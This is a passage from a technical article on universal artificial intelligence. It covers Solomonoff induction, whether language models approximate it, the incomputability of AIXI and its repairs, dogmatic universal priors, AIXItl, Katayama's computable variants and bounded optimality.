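People rarely use a network on exactly the mixture of sources it trained on. Li and Teng therefore consider a test distribution w′ that gives no source more than C times its training weight. Let ξ′ be the mixture built from the test weights, which is the best possible predictor for the test. The average error of ρ on the test then exceeds that of ξ′ by at most

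ln 2 · (√(log₂ C) + √(C·η))².

The table gives this bound for η = 0.001.

| Test sources | C | Bound on the extra error |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in training | 1 | 0.0007 |
| Only a family with 1% of the training weight | 100 | 5.8 |
| A single source with weight 2^(−20) | 2²⁰ | about 940 |

The first and last rows recover the average-case and worst-case results, up to a constant. Whether a family of sources is safe depends on its total weight, so a large family can be safe even if each source in it is rare.

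The theorem also covers fine-tuning, which is further training on new tasks. If half of the fine-tuning data comes from the new tasks and half repeats the original data, C is 2 and the bound is below 0.8 for both. This assumes that fine-tuning reaches the same η on the combined data, which may be difficult in practice.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Large language models also learn by minimising log loss on sequences from many sources, so it is tempting to describe them as approximations to Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues write only that one could argue for a rough approximation. Young and Witbrock proposed Transformers as bounded approximations to it. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make the stronger claim to have proved that training approximates the Solomonoff prior and that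 next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

A model that gives a text x the probability P(x) can compress it to about −log₂ P(x) bits. In their proof, they combine the compressed text with a count of decoding steps and a random seed to form a program that prints x and then continues it. Including the model's weights would make this program enormous, so they build the weights into the universal machine, which keeps them out of the program's length. They define a surrogate prior, M̄ (not the measure mixture discussed earlier), by adding up 2^(−length) over these programs. These are among the programs that print x on their machine, so M̄(x) ≤ M(x). Training lowers the model's loss, which shortens the compressed texts and raises M̄.

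This proves an inequality in one direction, a form of dominance, which means that M predicts nearly as well as the language model. Showing that the language model predicts nearly as well as M would require the opposite inequality. Wan and Mei don't prove it and simply write that the two sets of predictions are approximately equal. The same construction would work for a model that treats every text as fair coin flips. That model always gives the next digit of 0000... a probability of 1/2, while M's probability for it tends to 1.

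Wan and Mei's estimate also includes two extra bits of code per token. The probability given by the surrogate M̄ therefore shrinks by a factor of four per token relative to the model's, while M always stays within a constant factor of the model's probability or above it. So for a fixed model, M̄ gets further from M as the text gets longer. A more efficient code would fix this, but the inequality would still be missing. According to Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that the surrogate is already close to the Solomonoff prior. This is most of what Wan and Mei set out to prove.

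Wan and Mei also tested ways to choose examples for a model's prompt. Examples whose correct label the model had given a low probability led to better classification than those whose correct label it had given a high probability. This held for all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, with gains from 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. The advice may be useful, but the case for showing a learner what it gets wrong doesn't depend on Solomonoff's theory.

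In theory, a language model trained to the minimum of its loss would match the mixture of sources behind its training text. People wrote most of that text, and nothing guarantees that its sources have weights close to 2^(−K). Real models also depart from Bayesian mixtures of any kind. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian prediction must equal the average of the predictions that could follow one more observation. Genewein and colleagues cite tests by Falck and colleagues that found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models. Genewein and colleagues correctly reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the loss, but this means the theory alone can't establish how any actual model behaves.

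Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits generated by simple programs. They compared each model with a code that predicts symbols from how often they have appeared so far, much like Laplace's rule. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.1 never needs more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits beyond what the code needs. After 24 symbols, the best model needed 4.5 more bits than the code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three best models, as it would for a mixture that gave the code a smaller weight, but it kept growing for others.

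The weight of 0.1 is arbitrary, and the models gave some probability to continuations that were not valid digits, which a language model has no reason to rule out at first. Zenil and colleagues also favour a rival approach based on explicit searches for programs. Still, a deficit that keeps growing is evidence that the models do not predict like a mixture that includes even this simple code, whatever its weight.

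### The ideal as a "gold standard"

Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems. On this view, researchers use the ideal as a target to approximate, so nobody needs to run it. Sterkenburg raises two objections.

The first is that calling machine learning an approximation of the ideal is uninformative, because every computable predictor counts as one. For any such predictor, one can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within certain limits on time and program length. On that machine, Solomonoff induction restricted to those limits is identical to the predictor, and the restricted version approaches the full one as the limits grow. Wan and Mei do something similar when they build a language model into the universal machine.

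The second objection concerns the advice to approximate the ideal. The theory recommends the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines equally, because they all learn every computable source, so it doesn't show which one to approximate. It also doesn't show which of two approximations is better in the short term. The guarantee of learning every computable source can't be used to compare approximations either, since none of them keeps it. Sterkenburg thinks the remaining advice is to include as many hypotheses as possible, which doesn't require so much mathematics.

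Sterkenburg applies the same reasoning to a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who found that networks with random weights tend to compute functions that a standard compression program can describe briefly. He finds this interesting as a fact about one particular bias. But every predictor favours data that have short descriptions in some code, so he sees little reason to treat this bias as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity.

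Li and Teng's bounds answer part of the first objection. For a fixed machine and number of digits, we can rank predictors by their gap η, and a smaller η gives a better guarantee on average. For example, the gap of a predictor that always answers 50/50 grows in proportion to the number of digits, because the mixture contains many predictable sources. This predictor is therefore a poor approximation on any machine chosen in advance. Sterkenburg's construction works only because the machine is chosen to suit the predictor.

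The bounds show how much the choice of machine can matter, though not which machine to choose. Suppose the lengths of the shortest programs on two machines differ by at most c bits. If training uses one machine's prior and the test uses the other's, Li and Teng bound the extra error by a term of order c + 4^c·η. With η = 0.001, the second part is about 1,000 for c = 10 and about 10⁵⁷ for c = 100. The bound is therefore useful only if the machines are very similar or η is far smaller than training is likely to make it.

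Li and Teng advise giving important but rare tasks a larger share of the training data. If a family of such tasks receives a share λ, its extra error is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ. Someone has to decide which tasks are important, and the universality theorem of Grau-Moya and colleagues doesn't help with that choice because it holds for a very wide range of weightings. Sterkenburg similarly recommends accepting that every learning method has a bias and thinking hard about what that bias should be.

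## AIXI: how far from computable the ideal agent is

AIXI has to act as well as predict. It predicts with a mixture much like the Solomonoff prior M and uses the predictions to choose the action with the highest expected reward.

### The interaction and the mixture of environments

At each step t, the agent picks an action aₜ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy assigns an action to every possible history. The setup places the agent outside its environment and takes the reward as given.

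An environment ν gives each sequence of percepts a probability that may depend on the agent's earlier actions but not on later ones. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below, including environments that may stop producing percepts. The universal mixture is

ξ(e₁...eₜ | a₁...aₜ) = the sum of w(ν) · ν(e₁...eₜ | a₁...aₜ) over all environments ν,

where w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)) and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν on the chosen universal machine. Like M, ξ is lower semicomputable.

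An agent that lives forever could collect an infinite total reward in many ways, which would make its options hard to compare. The definition therefore multiplies the reward at each step t by a discount γₜ from a sequence whose sum is finite. If γₜ is 2^(−t), a reward at step 11 counts 1/1,024 as much as the same reward at step 1. Alternatively, the agent can have a finite lifetime of m steps, so that all rewards up to step m count equally and later ones count for nothing. Γₜ is the sum of the discounts from step t onwards.

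The value of a history, in Hutter's original definition, is

```
V(history) = (1/Γₜ) · the limit, as m grows, of
    max over aₜ, sum over eₜ, ..., max over aₘ, sum over eₘ of
    (γₜrₜ + ... + γₘrₘ) · ξ(eₜ...eₘ | history, aₜ...aₘ)
```

We evaluate this expression backwards from the last step, m. At that step, we average the total reward over the percepts that could follow each action, and keep the action with the highest average. We then do the same for step m − 1, and so on back to the present, where AIXI takes the action with the highest average. This procedure, called expectimax, is Shannon's minimax search with averages in place of the opponent's best replies. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1, and letting m go to infinity extends the search to an infinite future.

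### One decision with two levers

Suppose there are only two environments, and the agent can pull a left or a right lever. The left lever gives a reward of 1/2 in both. The right lever gives a reward of 0 in the poor environment, which has weight 3/4, and 1 in the rich environment, which has weight 1/4.

With one step remaining, the left lever is better, since the right one yields only 1/4 on average. With four steps, an agent that starts with the right lever learns immediately which environment it is in. In the rich one, it keeps pulling the right lever and collects 4. In the poor one, it gets nothing from the first pull, switches to the left lever and collects 1.5. The average is 1/4 · 4 + 3/4 · 1.5 = 2.125. Starting with the left lever yields at most 2 on average, because that pull reveals nothing about the environment.

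| Steps left | Best total after left first | Best total after right first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.125 |

So the agent explores when it has enough time left to use what it learns, and the formula needs no separate term for curiosity. With three steps left, the arithmetic shows that the two actions are worth exactly the same. But AIXI averages over infinitely many environments, so we can only estimate the values of its actions, and ties become a serious problem.

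### Why no program computes AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. The proof is a version of Putnam's argument for agents:

1. Suppose some program computes AIXI's actions. We write an environment that runs this program. It pays 0 as long as the agent does what the program does, and 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else.
2. This environment is computable, so the mixture gives it some positive weight w.
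3. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy. In this environment those rewards are all 0, so the value it expects eventually falls below w.
4. Deviating is worth at least w, because the environment would then pay 1 forever, and its weight has not fallen, since it predicted every percept with certainty.
5. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the first step.

M's predictions are not computable either, but they are limit computable. Leike and Hutter found that AIXI, as originally defined, may not even be limit computable, in which case no program's guesses about AIXI's actions are guaranteed to settle on the right ones. They trace this to ties between actions and to the way the formula treats environments that end.

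### Ties between actions

Suppose actions α and β are both worth exactly 0.5, and a program produces estimates that approach both values from below.

| Stage | Estimate for α | Estimate for β | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | α |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | β |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.45 | α |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.49 | β |
| 5 | 0.498 | 0.49 | α |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.499 | β |

The estimates for α and β both converge, but if the two actions are equally good, which estimate is higher can keep changing forever. If α were worth 0.5 and β only 0.45, α's estimate would eventually stay higher. Either of two equal actions would do, but the agent has to find out whether they are equal, and at any finite stage a tie looks the same as a very small difference.

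Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that this can make exact optimality impossible to approximate. A simplified version of his environment draws a number i with probability 2^(−i). Action β always pays 1 from then on. Action α pays the same, but only if a program P prints at least i digits. Once P has printed j digits, we know α is worth at least 1 − 2^(−j), so α is worth as much as β exactly when P prints infinitely many digits. If the agent chooses α in a tie, its choice tells us whether P prints infinitely many digits. This is a Π₂ question, and no program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer for every P. If the agent chooses β in a tie, swapping the two actions gives the same result.

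The agent can avoid this problem by accepting an action that is almost the best. For example, it could keep its current choice until another action's estimate is more than 0.1 higher. In the table above, it would choose α at stage 1 and never change, because β's estimate is never more than 0.05 higher. If β's true value were 0.7, the difference would eventually exceed 0.1 and the agent would switch. Since the estimates converge, it can switch only finitely many times.

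A policy is epsilon-optimal if its value is within ε of the best achievable value after every history. Small losses at successive decisions add up, so the margin allowed at each decision has to be smaller than ε. Leike and Hutter point out that ε can also shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so giving up exact optimality loses very little value.

### Environments that end

The other problem arises only with an infinite horizon, where the original formula counts only rewards in histories that never end. The formula adds up the rewards to step m and multiplies the sum by the probability of the whole history to step m. If the environment stops after ten steps, that probability is zero for every m above 10, so the ten rewards the agent received drop out of the calculation as m grows.

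Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original formula assigns α a value of zero, so the agent takes β and gives up 99% of the reward it could have had. The formula therefore doesn't define an agent that maximises expected reward, which was its purpose.

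It also makes the values harder to approximate, because whether an environment goes on forever is a Π₂ question. The measure mixture M̄ has the same defect, since it discards every program that eventually stops printing. Settling for an epsilon-optimal action doesn't help. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that gives a large weight to an environment where the agent chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2 at each step forever. The second gives a reward of 1 at each step, but the environment ends unless the answer to some Π₂ question is yes. If the environment ends, the original formula counts none of the second action's rewards. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8 whether the answer is yes or no, so even an agent that tolerates an error of 1/9 has to answer the question correctly.

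They replace the original, "iterative" value function with a recursive one:

W(history) = (1/Γₜ) · the sum, over each step k from t onwards, of γₖ times the expected reward at step k,

where a reward counts in proportion to the probability that the environment gets as far as paying it. In the example, α is now worth 100 times as much as β. And because no reward is negative, looking further ahead can only add to the sum. We can therefore approach the sum from below, along with the probability of the history that we divide by, and the ratio is limit computable for the same reason that M's predictions are.

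Hutter's definition was a natural extension of game-tree search. The two value functions agree in a game that always reaches its last move. They differ only because ξ is a semimeasure, whose probabilities sum to less than one.

The recursive function treats the missing probability as a chance of death, after which there are no more rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what happens next. They show that if 0 is the lowest possible reward, both readings give the same values, provided that an ignorant agent assumes the worst. Otherwise the readings can lead to different actions. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the environment each time. With discounts of 2^(−t), always taking action 1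 has a value of 1. Always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3 if the end means death, but 4/3 if it only means that the agent can't predict further and the lowest possible reward is 1. Both readings are exact, so anyone defining such an agent has to choose one.

### The levels before and after the repairs

Leike and Hutter placed each version of AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy. Each table cell gives a level at which some policy of that kind exists, followed by the best lower bound they proved.

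| Agent | Exactly optimal | Epsilon-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Original AIXI, infinite horizon | Δ₄, Π₂-hard | Δ₃, Π₂-hard |
| Original AIXI, finite lifetime | Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| Recursive AIXI, infinite horizon | Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| An agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |

A Δ₄ problem needs a level-3 halting oracle. Each repair lowers the level by one, and both together bring AIXI down to Δ₂, where an ordinary program can approximate it. The last row covers planning without learning. If the agent already knows a computable environment and can compute the discounts, an ordinary program can find an epsilon-optimal action, because it can ignore rewards so far in the future that they hardly count. AIXI's remaining difficulty comes from having to learn the environment.

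The lower bounds for AIXI hold for particular universal machines that Leike and Hutter constructed. Leike's result about ties concerns a specially designed environment, not the universal mixture. For AIXI itself, the infinite horizon is the only feature known to place it outside Δ₂, and the Σ₁ bound does not rule out an exactly optimal recursive AIXI that is limit computable.

### Must an ideal agent be limit computable?

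Leike and Hutter looked for these repairs to meet their own requirement that an ideal agent be limit computable, so that it can guide practical research. In one sense, though, every agent has a computable approximation, however high the agent is in the hierarchy. With discounts of 2^(−t), everything after the tenth step contributes less than 0.001 to the value. If there are four possible percepts, a table with 349,525 entries can list what AIXI would do in every situation it could meet in those ten steps. A program that follows the table and then acts arbitrarily will score within 0.001 of AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this argument in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to show that computable policies come arbitrarily close to any policy's score. But nobody knows how to fill in the table. Limit computability adds a known program that will eventually fill in suitable entries,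 which is the best reason for the criterion.

Limit computability is a weak guide to practice, though, because, as with M, nobody knows when it is safe to stop calculating. An agent that stops too early may do something it can't undo, whereas a predictor makes one bad forecast. Limit computability also ignores how much computation is used. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's policy maximises reward without counting the agent's own computation, so the theory leaves out the computation saved by doing a piece of work once and reusing the result, which real agents depend on heavily.

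Another objection is that the criterion is too strict. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) uses AIXI's theory to mark the endpoint of a scale of machine intelligence, and an endpoint can be useful even if no program converges on it.

The history of the two value functions suggests that limit computability works well as a warning sign of problems in an agent's definition. Leike and Hutter introduced the recursive value function mainly to make AIXI easier to approximate, and it also turned out to be the one that maximises expected reward. However, limit computability is very little help in judging whether a useful agent can be built.

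### Universal machines that ruin AIXI's behaviour

The discussion so far has assumed a particular choice of universal machine. For prediction, changing the machine adds at most a constant to the total loss. In *Bad Universal Priors*, Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee, and they construct two kinds of machine that make it behave badly.

The first makes AIXI indifferent to its own actions. Suppose the agent has two actions and a lifetime of m steps. The new machine reads m extra bits before each program and swaps the two actions at step k if the kth bit is 1. The mixture treats these bits as fair coin flips, so whatever the agent does, each action reaches the environment with probability 1/2. All policies then have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is clearly artificial, since all its programs are at least m bits long.

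The other construction, the dogmatic prior, is harder to dismiss. It starts with any computable policy π, such as "always pull the left lever", and an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. Giving this environment 100 times as much weight as ξ still produces a universal mixture, because every environment keeps some positive weight.

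While the agent follows π, the two components make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights. If it deviates, it expects at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, or about 0.0099. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5, so the agent pulls it forever, even if the right lever would give 1. It abandons π only if it expects π to yield almost no reward.

M would recover from a bias like this because it observes the next digit whatever it predicted. AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes, so it learns to predict those accurately but can remain wrong forever about the actions it avoids. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted digit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing. The problem disappears if the agent maximizes only the next reward, because expected later punishment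 then can't affect its choices.

Running the original machine's programs on this dogmatic one takes only seven extra bits. Switching machines would therefore add at most seven bits to a predictor's total loss over an infinite sequence, but it can keep AIXI from ever trying the better lever.

These constructions also undermine the claims that AIXI is optimal:

- Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average value over all environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the highest score if the test uses the same machine as the agent. With a different machine, its score can be close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.
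- A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but so does every other policy. For any two policies that act differently at some point, there is an environment that pays 1 forever for the first one's choice and 0 for the other's.

Leike concludes that no optimality result for AIXI remains that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior.

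More exploration can remove the dependence on the machine in the long run. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp sometimes gives up reward to gather information. Under suitable discounting, its average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero in every computable environment, and Leike and Hutter built a limit-computable version. But the agent has to try actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous. Some environments contain traps, where one wrong action means low rewards forever. An agent that never enters a trap can't rule out that it would have found high rewards there. If it does enter, it counts as optimal from then on, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

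### A free parameter or a missing specification?

AIXI is fully defined once we name a universal machine, a discount function and a rule for ties. We could use an existing programming language and write the whole agent as code that calls halting oracles. The universal machine is a free parameter, like the search depth of a chess program, unlike the undefined "goodness" of a chess move, which nobody could calculate on any machine.

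Requiring AIXI to use a "natural" machine doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has defined "natural" in a way that settles which machine to use. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of probabilities he was looking for doesn't exist. We could instead require short translations to and from a reference machine, but we would still have to choose that machine. The dogmatic machine would also pass a fairly strict version of this test if its dogma is simple, because the translation is seven bits in one direction and would be short in the other.

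Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the choice of machine either. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a weighted average of the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one simple machine by convention and treat any other differences between people as prior information. This is sensible for prediction, where a bad choice of machine adds only a bounded amount of error. For AIXI, such an agreement would specify which agent we mean but give us no reason to expect it to behave well.

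A stricter approach is to accept only the predictions that hold for every universal machine, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) does for a theory built on M. On every machine, AIXI is incomputable and learns to predict the consequences of its own policy. But almost nothing about its choice of actions holds on every machine, because a suitable machine can make it imitate any computable policy for as long as that policy earns a reasonable reward.

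An ordinary programming language might be an adequate choice of machine. A program that punishes every departure from a rule is about as long as one that rewards it, so their effects might roughly cancel. This is a plausible conjecture about particular languages, but it can't be derived from the general theory. AIXI is therefore best described as a family of fully specified agents, one for each machine. Calling AIXI the ideal agent requires a standard for choosing among them, which has not been specified.

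## AIXItl: a computable agent with limits on time and program length

A program that approximates AIXI in the limit can take any amount of time to settle on a good action. Hutter also designed AIXItl, an agent that always finishes its calculations and is named for its limits on time (t) and program length (l). He outlined it in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) and gave the details in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007).

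Ideally, an agent that uses t steps per cycle (one action and the percept that follows) would do at least as well as every other agent that uses t steps per cycle. Hutter thought such an agent might not exist, so he aimed for one that needs c·t steps, where c is a constant.

### Limiting the environments

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to limit its environment programs to l bits and t steps, as with Solomonoff induction, and then plan with expectimax as before. Each cycle takes time on the order of 2^l · t multiplied by the number of possible futures the agent considers. With two actions, four percepts and ten steps of lookahead, there are 8¹⁰ futures, or about a billion.

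Hutter expected this agent to beat every agent that plans by expectimax with a single environment program from the list. He considered this a poor result because those rivals are weak. In chess, they correspond to brute-force search, which plays very badly within a reasonable time. He therefore applied the limits to the agent's possible policies instead. The new agent runs every short, fast policy program and follows whichever is currently best.

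### Why the programs need proofs

To pick the best program, we need to know each one's expected reward under the mixture ξ, which no algorithm can compute exactly. Hutter's solution is for each program to output, in every cycle, an action and an estimate of its total future reward. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

The lever example from the previous section shows what can go wrong. The left lever always gives a reward of 1/2, and the right lever gives 1 in the rich environment (weight 1/4) and 0 in the poor one (weight 3/4). Suppose four pulls remain and there are three programs to choose from.

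| Program | Policy | True expected total | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always pull left | 2 | 2 |
| B | Pull right once, then use the better lever | 2.125 | 1.9 |
| C | Always pull right | 1 | 4 |

An agent that trusted every claim would follow C and collect 1 on average, the worst result of the three. A longer list of programs would not help, because for every action there is a very short program that always recommends it and claims the maximum reward. We therefore couldn't use the highest claims to tell which action is good.

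Hutter therefore accepts only valid programs, meaning those whose reward estimates never exceed the true expected reward after any possible history. There are infinitely many histories, so we can't establish validity by testing. AIXItl instead searches for a mathematical proof of validity.

Some programs are easy to prove valid, such as one that estimates its expected reward from below for a fixed number of steps and uses the result as its claim. This estimate can't be too high, because ξ is lower semicomputable and Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative. With enough steps, such claims come arbitrarily close to the best achievable value. Wyeth and Hutter note that the value would generally not be lower semicomputable if rewards could be negative.

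Strictly speaking, a claim refers to the expected reward multiplied by the probability of the history so far. Dividing by that probability wouldn't change which claim is highest, but we could no longer approximate the result from below.

### The algorithm and its optimality theorem

AIXItl has a third limit, the maximum length of a proof, which Hutter writes as l_P. The algorithm works as follows:

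1. Go through all strings of l_P bits and check whether each one encodes a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some program is valid. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far, each for at most t steps. If a program doesn't finish in time, set its claim to 0 and its action to anything.
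4. Take the action that comes with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

The programs keep their working memory from one cycle to the next, so they can reuse earlier calculations.

The optimality theorem applies to any program p that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of validity no longer than l_P. In every cycle, whatever the history, AIXItl acts on a claim at least as high as p's. In this sense, Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p.

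The theorem leaves out valid programs whose proofs are too long or don't exist. Good actions also don't count in a program's favor unless its claims are high. In the table, AIXItl would reject C and follow A, although B is better, because B's claim is only 1.9. Hutter doubted that a sophisticated program could find good actions without some process of justifying them, but he admitted that this process might not yield a usable bound on reward. A trained neural network is probably an example, since it can choose good actions without calculating a bound.

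AIXItl can also earn less than the claim it acts on. Suppose the only valid programs are A and a new version of B that claims 2.1 before the first pull and 0 afterwards. AIXItl starts with B and pulls the right lever. With three pulls left, A claims 1.5 and B claims 0, so AIXItl switches to A and pulls left from then on. It collects 2.5 in the rich environment and 1.5 in the poor one, for an average of 1.75. This is less than the 2.1 that B claimed, and less than AIXItl would have collected by following A throughout. The problem disappears if B's later claims match its actual expected reward. But the theorem doesn't require this, so it doesn't guarantee that AIXItl earns as much as the programs it ranks above.

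Hutter also noticed that switching between programs can be difficult, because each program must be able to continue from a position that another has created. In chess, for example, it is hard to take over someone else's game halfway through. He expected few problems when the switch came between loosely connected episodes, such as one game and the next.

### What it costs

The time per cycle is of the order of 2^l · t. For l = 100, 2^l is about 10³⁰. If each program runs for a millisecond, one action takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, roughly three billion times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program holds only about 12 characters of ordinary text. For programs of 1,000 bytes, 2^l is about 10²⁴⁰⁸.

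The search for proofs happens only once, but it takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, or about 10³⁰⁷ for l_P = 1,000. Since proofs about a program are typically much longer than the program itself, the search takes far longer than all the cycles that follow in any reasonable lifetime. AIXItl's own code is very short because, apart from a fixed part, it only has to store the three limits.

Hutter concluded from the theorem that if some program of length l can outperform people in t steps per cycle, AIXItl will do so too, within the same time up to a very large constant factor. This holds only if the program also has a short enough proof of validity and high enough claims.

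### A finite guarantee compared with convergence

Convergence to AIXI in the limit doesn't guarantee anything about how an agent acts with a given amount of computation, and Hutter considered it of no direct practical use. The theorem about AIXItl applies from the first action, for any limits we choose on time and program length, and it specifies which programs AIXItl is compared with.

Leike nevertheless calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated". He would simply run the anytime algorithm for AIXI on a fixed compute budget. The result is also computable, and it converges to AIXI as the budget grows, which he says AIXItl does not. But this simpler agent lacks a performance guarantee against rivals with the same budget. Hutter's basic examples of valid programs are similar cut-off approximations, so with large enough time and length limits AIXItl includes them and acts on a claimed value at least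 as high as theirs, but it also has to run all the other programs.

Leike also shows that the proof requirement can leave AIXItl with no programs. He constructs a universal machine that starts cycle k by spending k steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the machine finds one, it outputs a claimed value of 2, although in Leike's version the true value is never above 1. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never finds a contradiction and behaves like an ordinary one. But a proof that any program is valid on this machine would also prove that the search never succeeds. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so if AIXItl uses it as its formal system, it will never be able to prove any program valid, whatever its limits.

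A stronger formal system could solve the problem on this machine, but Leike's construction works for any system that can't prove its own consistency. The machine is artificial, and the simple valid programs described above exist on ordinary machines. Still, the formal system is another choice that can make the agent fail. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXItl can be proved to converge using the lower semicomputability of the value function, depending on the strength of the proof system, and they cite a 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt for the theorem.

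### Katayama's variants

Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, removes the limits on length and time but requires environments to be written in a language in which every program finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus. There are still infinitely many environments to average over, but the long ones have so little weight that a finite number of environments is enough to compute the average to any given precision. Katayama uses this to prove that the value of each action is computable.

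Ties remain a problem, so Katayama changes the weight of each environment by a tiny random amount, for example at most one part in 2⁶⁴. Exact ties then have probability zero, so the agent can compute the best action with probability 1. He calls the result Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI).

Katayama argues that UCAI is more powerful because his languages can simulate a Turing machine with any fixed time limit, and the programs can have any length. This is a fair comparison with Hutter's first construction, which limits the environments. The final AIXItl limits only the policies, and its proofs concern expected reward under the full mixture ξ, so it takes account of environments that no UCAI agent can represent. Katayama doesn't compare UCAI with AIXItl's optimality theorem, which is about policies.

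UCAI can't cover all computable environments either. Its predictions are computable, so by Putnam's argument they fail on some computable sequence. Katayama thinks the restriction does little harm, because the world can carry out a long calculation over many cycles, as a physical computer does, and doesn't need to complete an unlimited calculation between one action and the next.

The proofs don't bound UCAI's computing time. Katayama expects it to do better than AIXItl even with a deadline, since it can skip long environment programs once shorter ones have determined which action to take. He reports no experiment that tests this. The 2022 survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* says that UCAI may be stronger than AIXItl but has the same problem with computing time.

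### Bounded optimality

AIXItl starts from an ideal with unlimited resources and cuts it down. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed to start from the machine. For a machine M and a set of environments E with known probabilities, an agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

the program p, among all those that M can run, with the highest expected value V(p, M, E).

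V measures what happens in the environment while the program runs on M, so slow calculation lowers the score. Russell and Subramanian contrast this with a chess program that would find the best move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and would then lose on time under tournament rules.

For example, a machine that sorts mail has to route each letter before the next one arrives. In one numerical example, an agent has three decision rules. Slower rules make better decisions, but a decision that comes too late has no value.

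| Rule | Running time | Quality | Score if the deadline is at 6 seconds | Score if the deadline is equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |

With unlimited time we would choose rule 3, but rule 2 scores higher under both deadlines. When the deadline is random, the agent can also run several rules in sequence and use the best decision it has so far. In this example, running rule 1 and then rule 2 also scores 0.25.

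Russell (2017) points out in *Defining Intelligence* that a best program always exists for a finite machine, because the machine can run only finitely many programs. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2^(67,000,000) different programs, and at least one of them has the highest expected score in tournament chess.

AIXItl does not meet this standard. It takes about 2^l · t steps per cycle, while the programs it competes with take t, so it can't run on the machine for which those programs were written. Its definition also assumes that the environment waits while it calculates, which is false in timed chess, where AIXItl would run out of time before making its first move.

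Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is a constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program running on a machine k times faster does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. AIXItl's theorem has a similar form, with k of the order of 2^l once the search for proofs is complete. But Russell and Subramanian would accept such a program only if k were not enormous, and 10³⁰ surely is. The theorem also covers only provably valid programs, and it compares their claimed performance rather than their actual results. AIXItl therefore isn't known to meet the looser standard even if we ignore the size of k.

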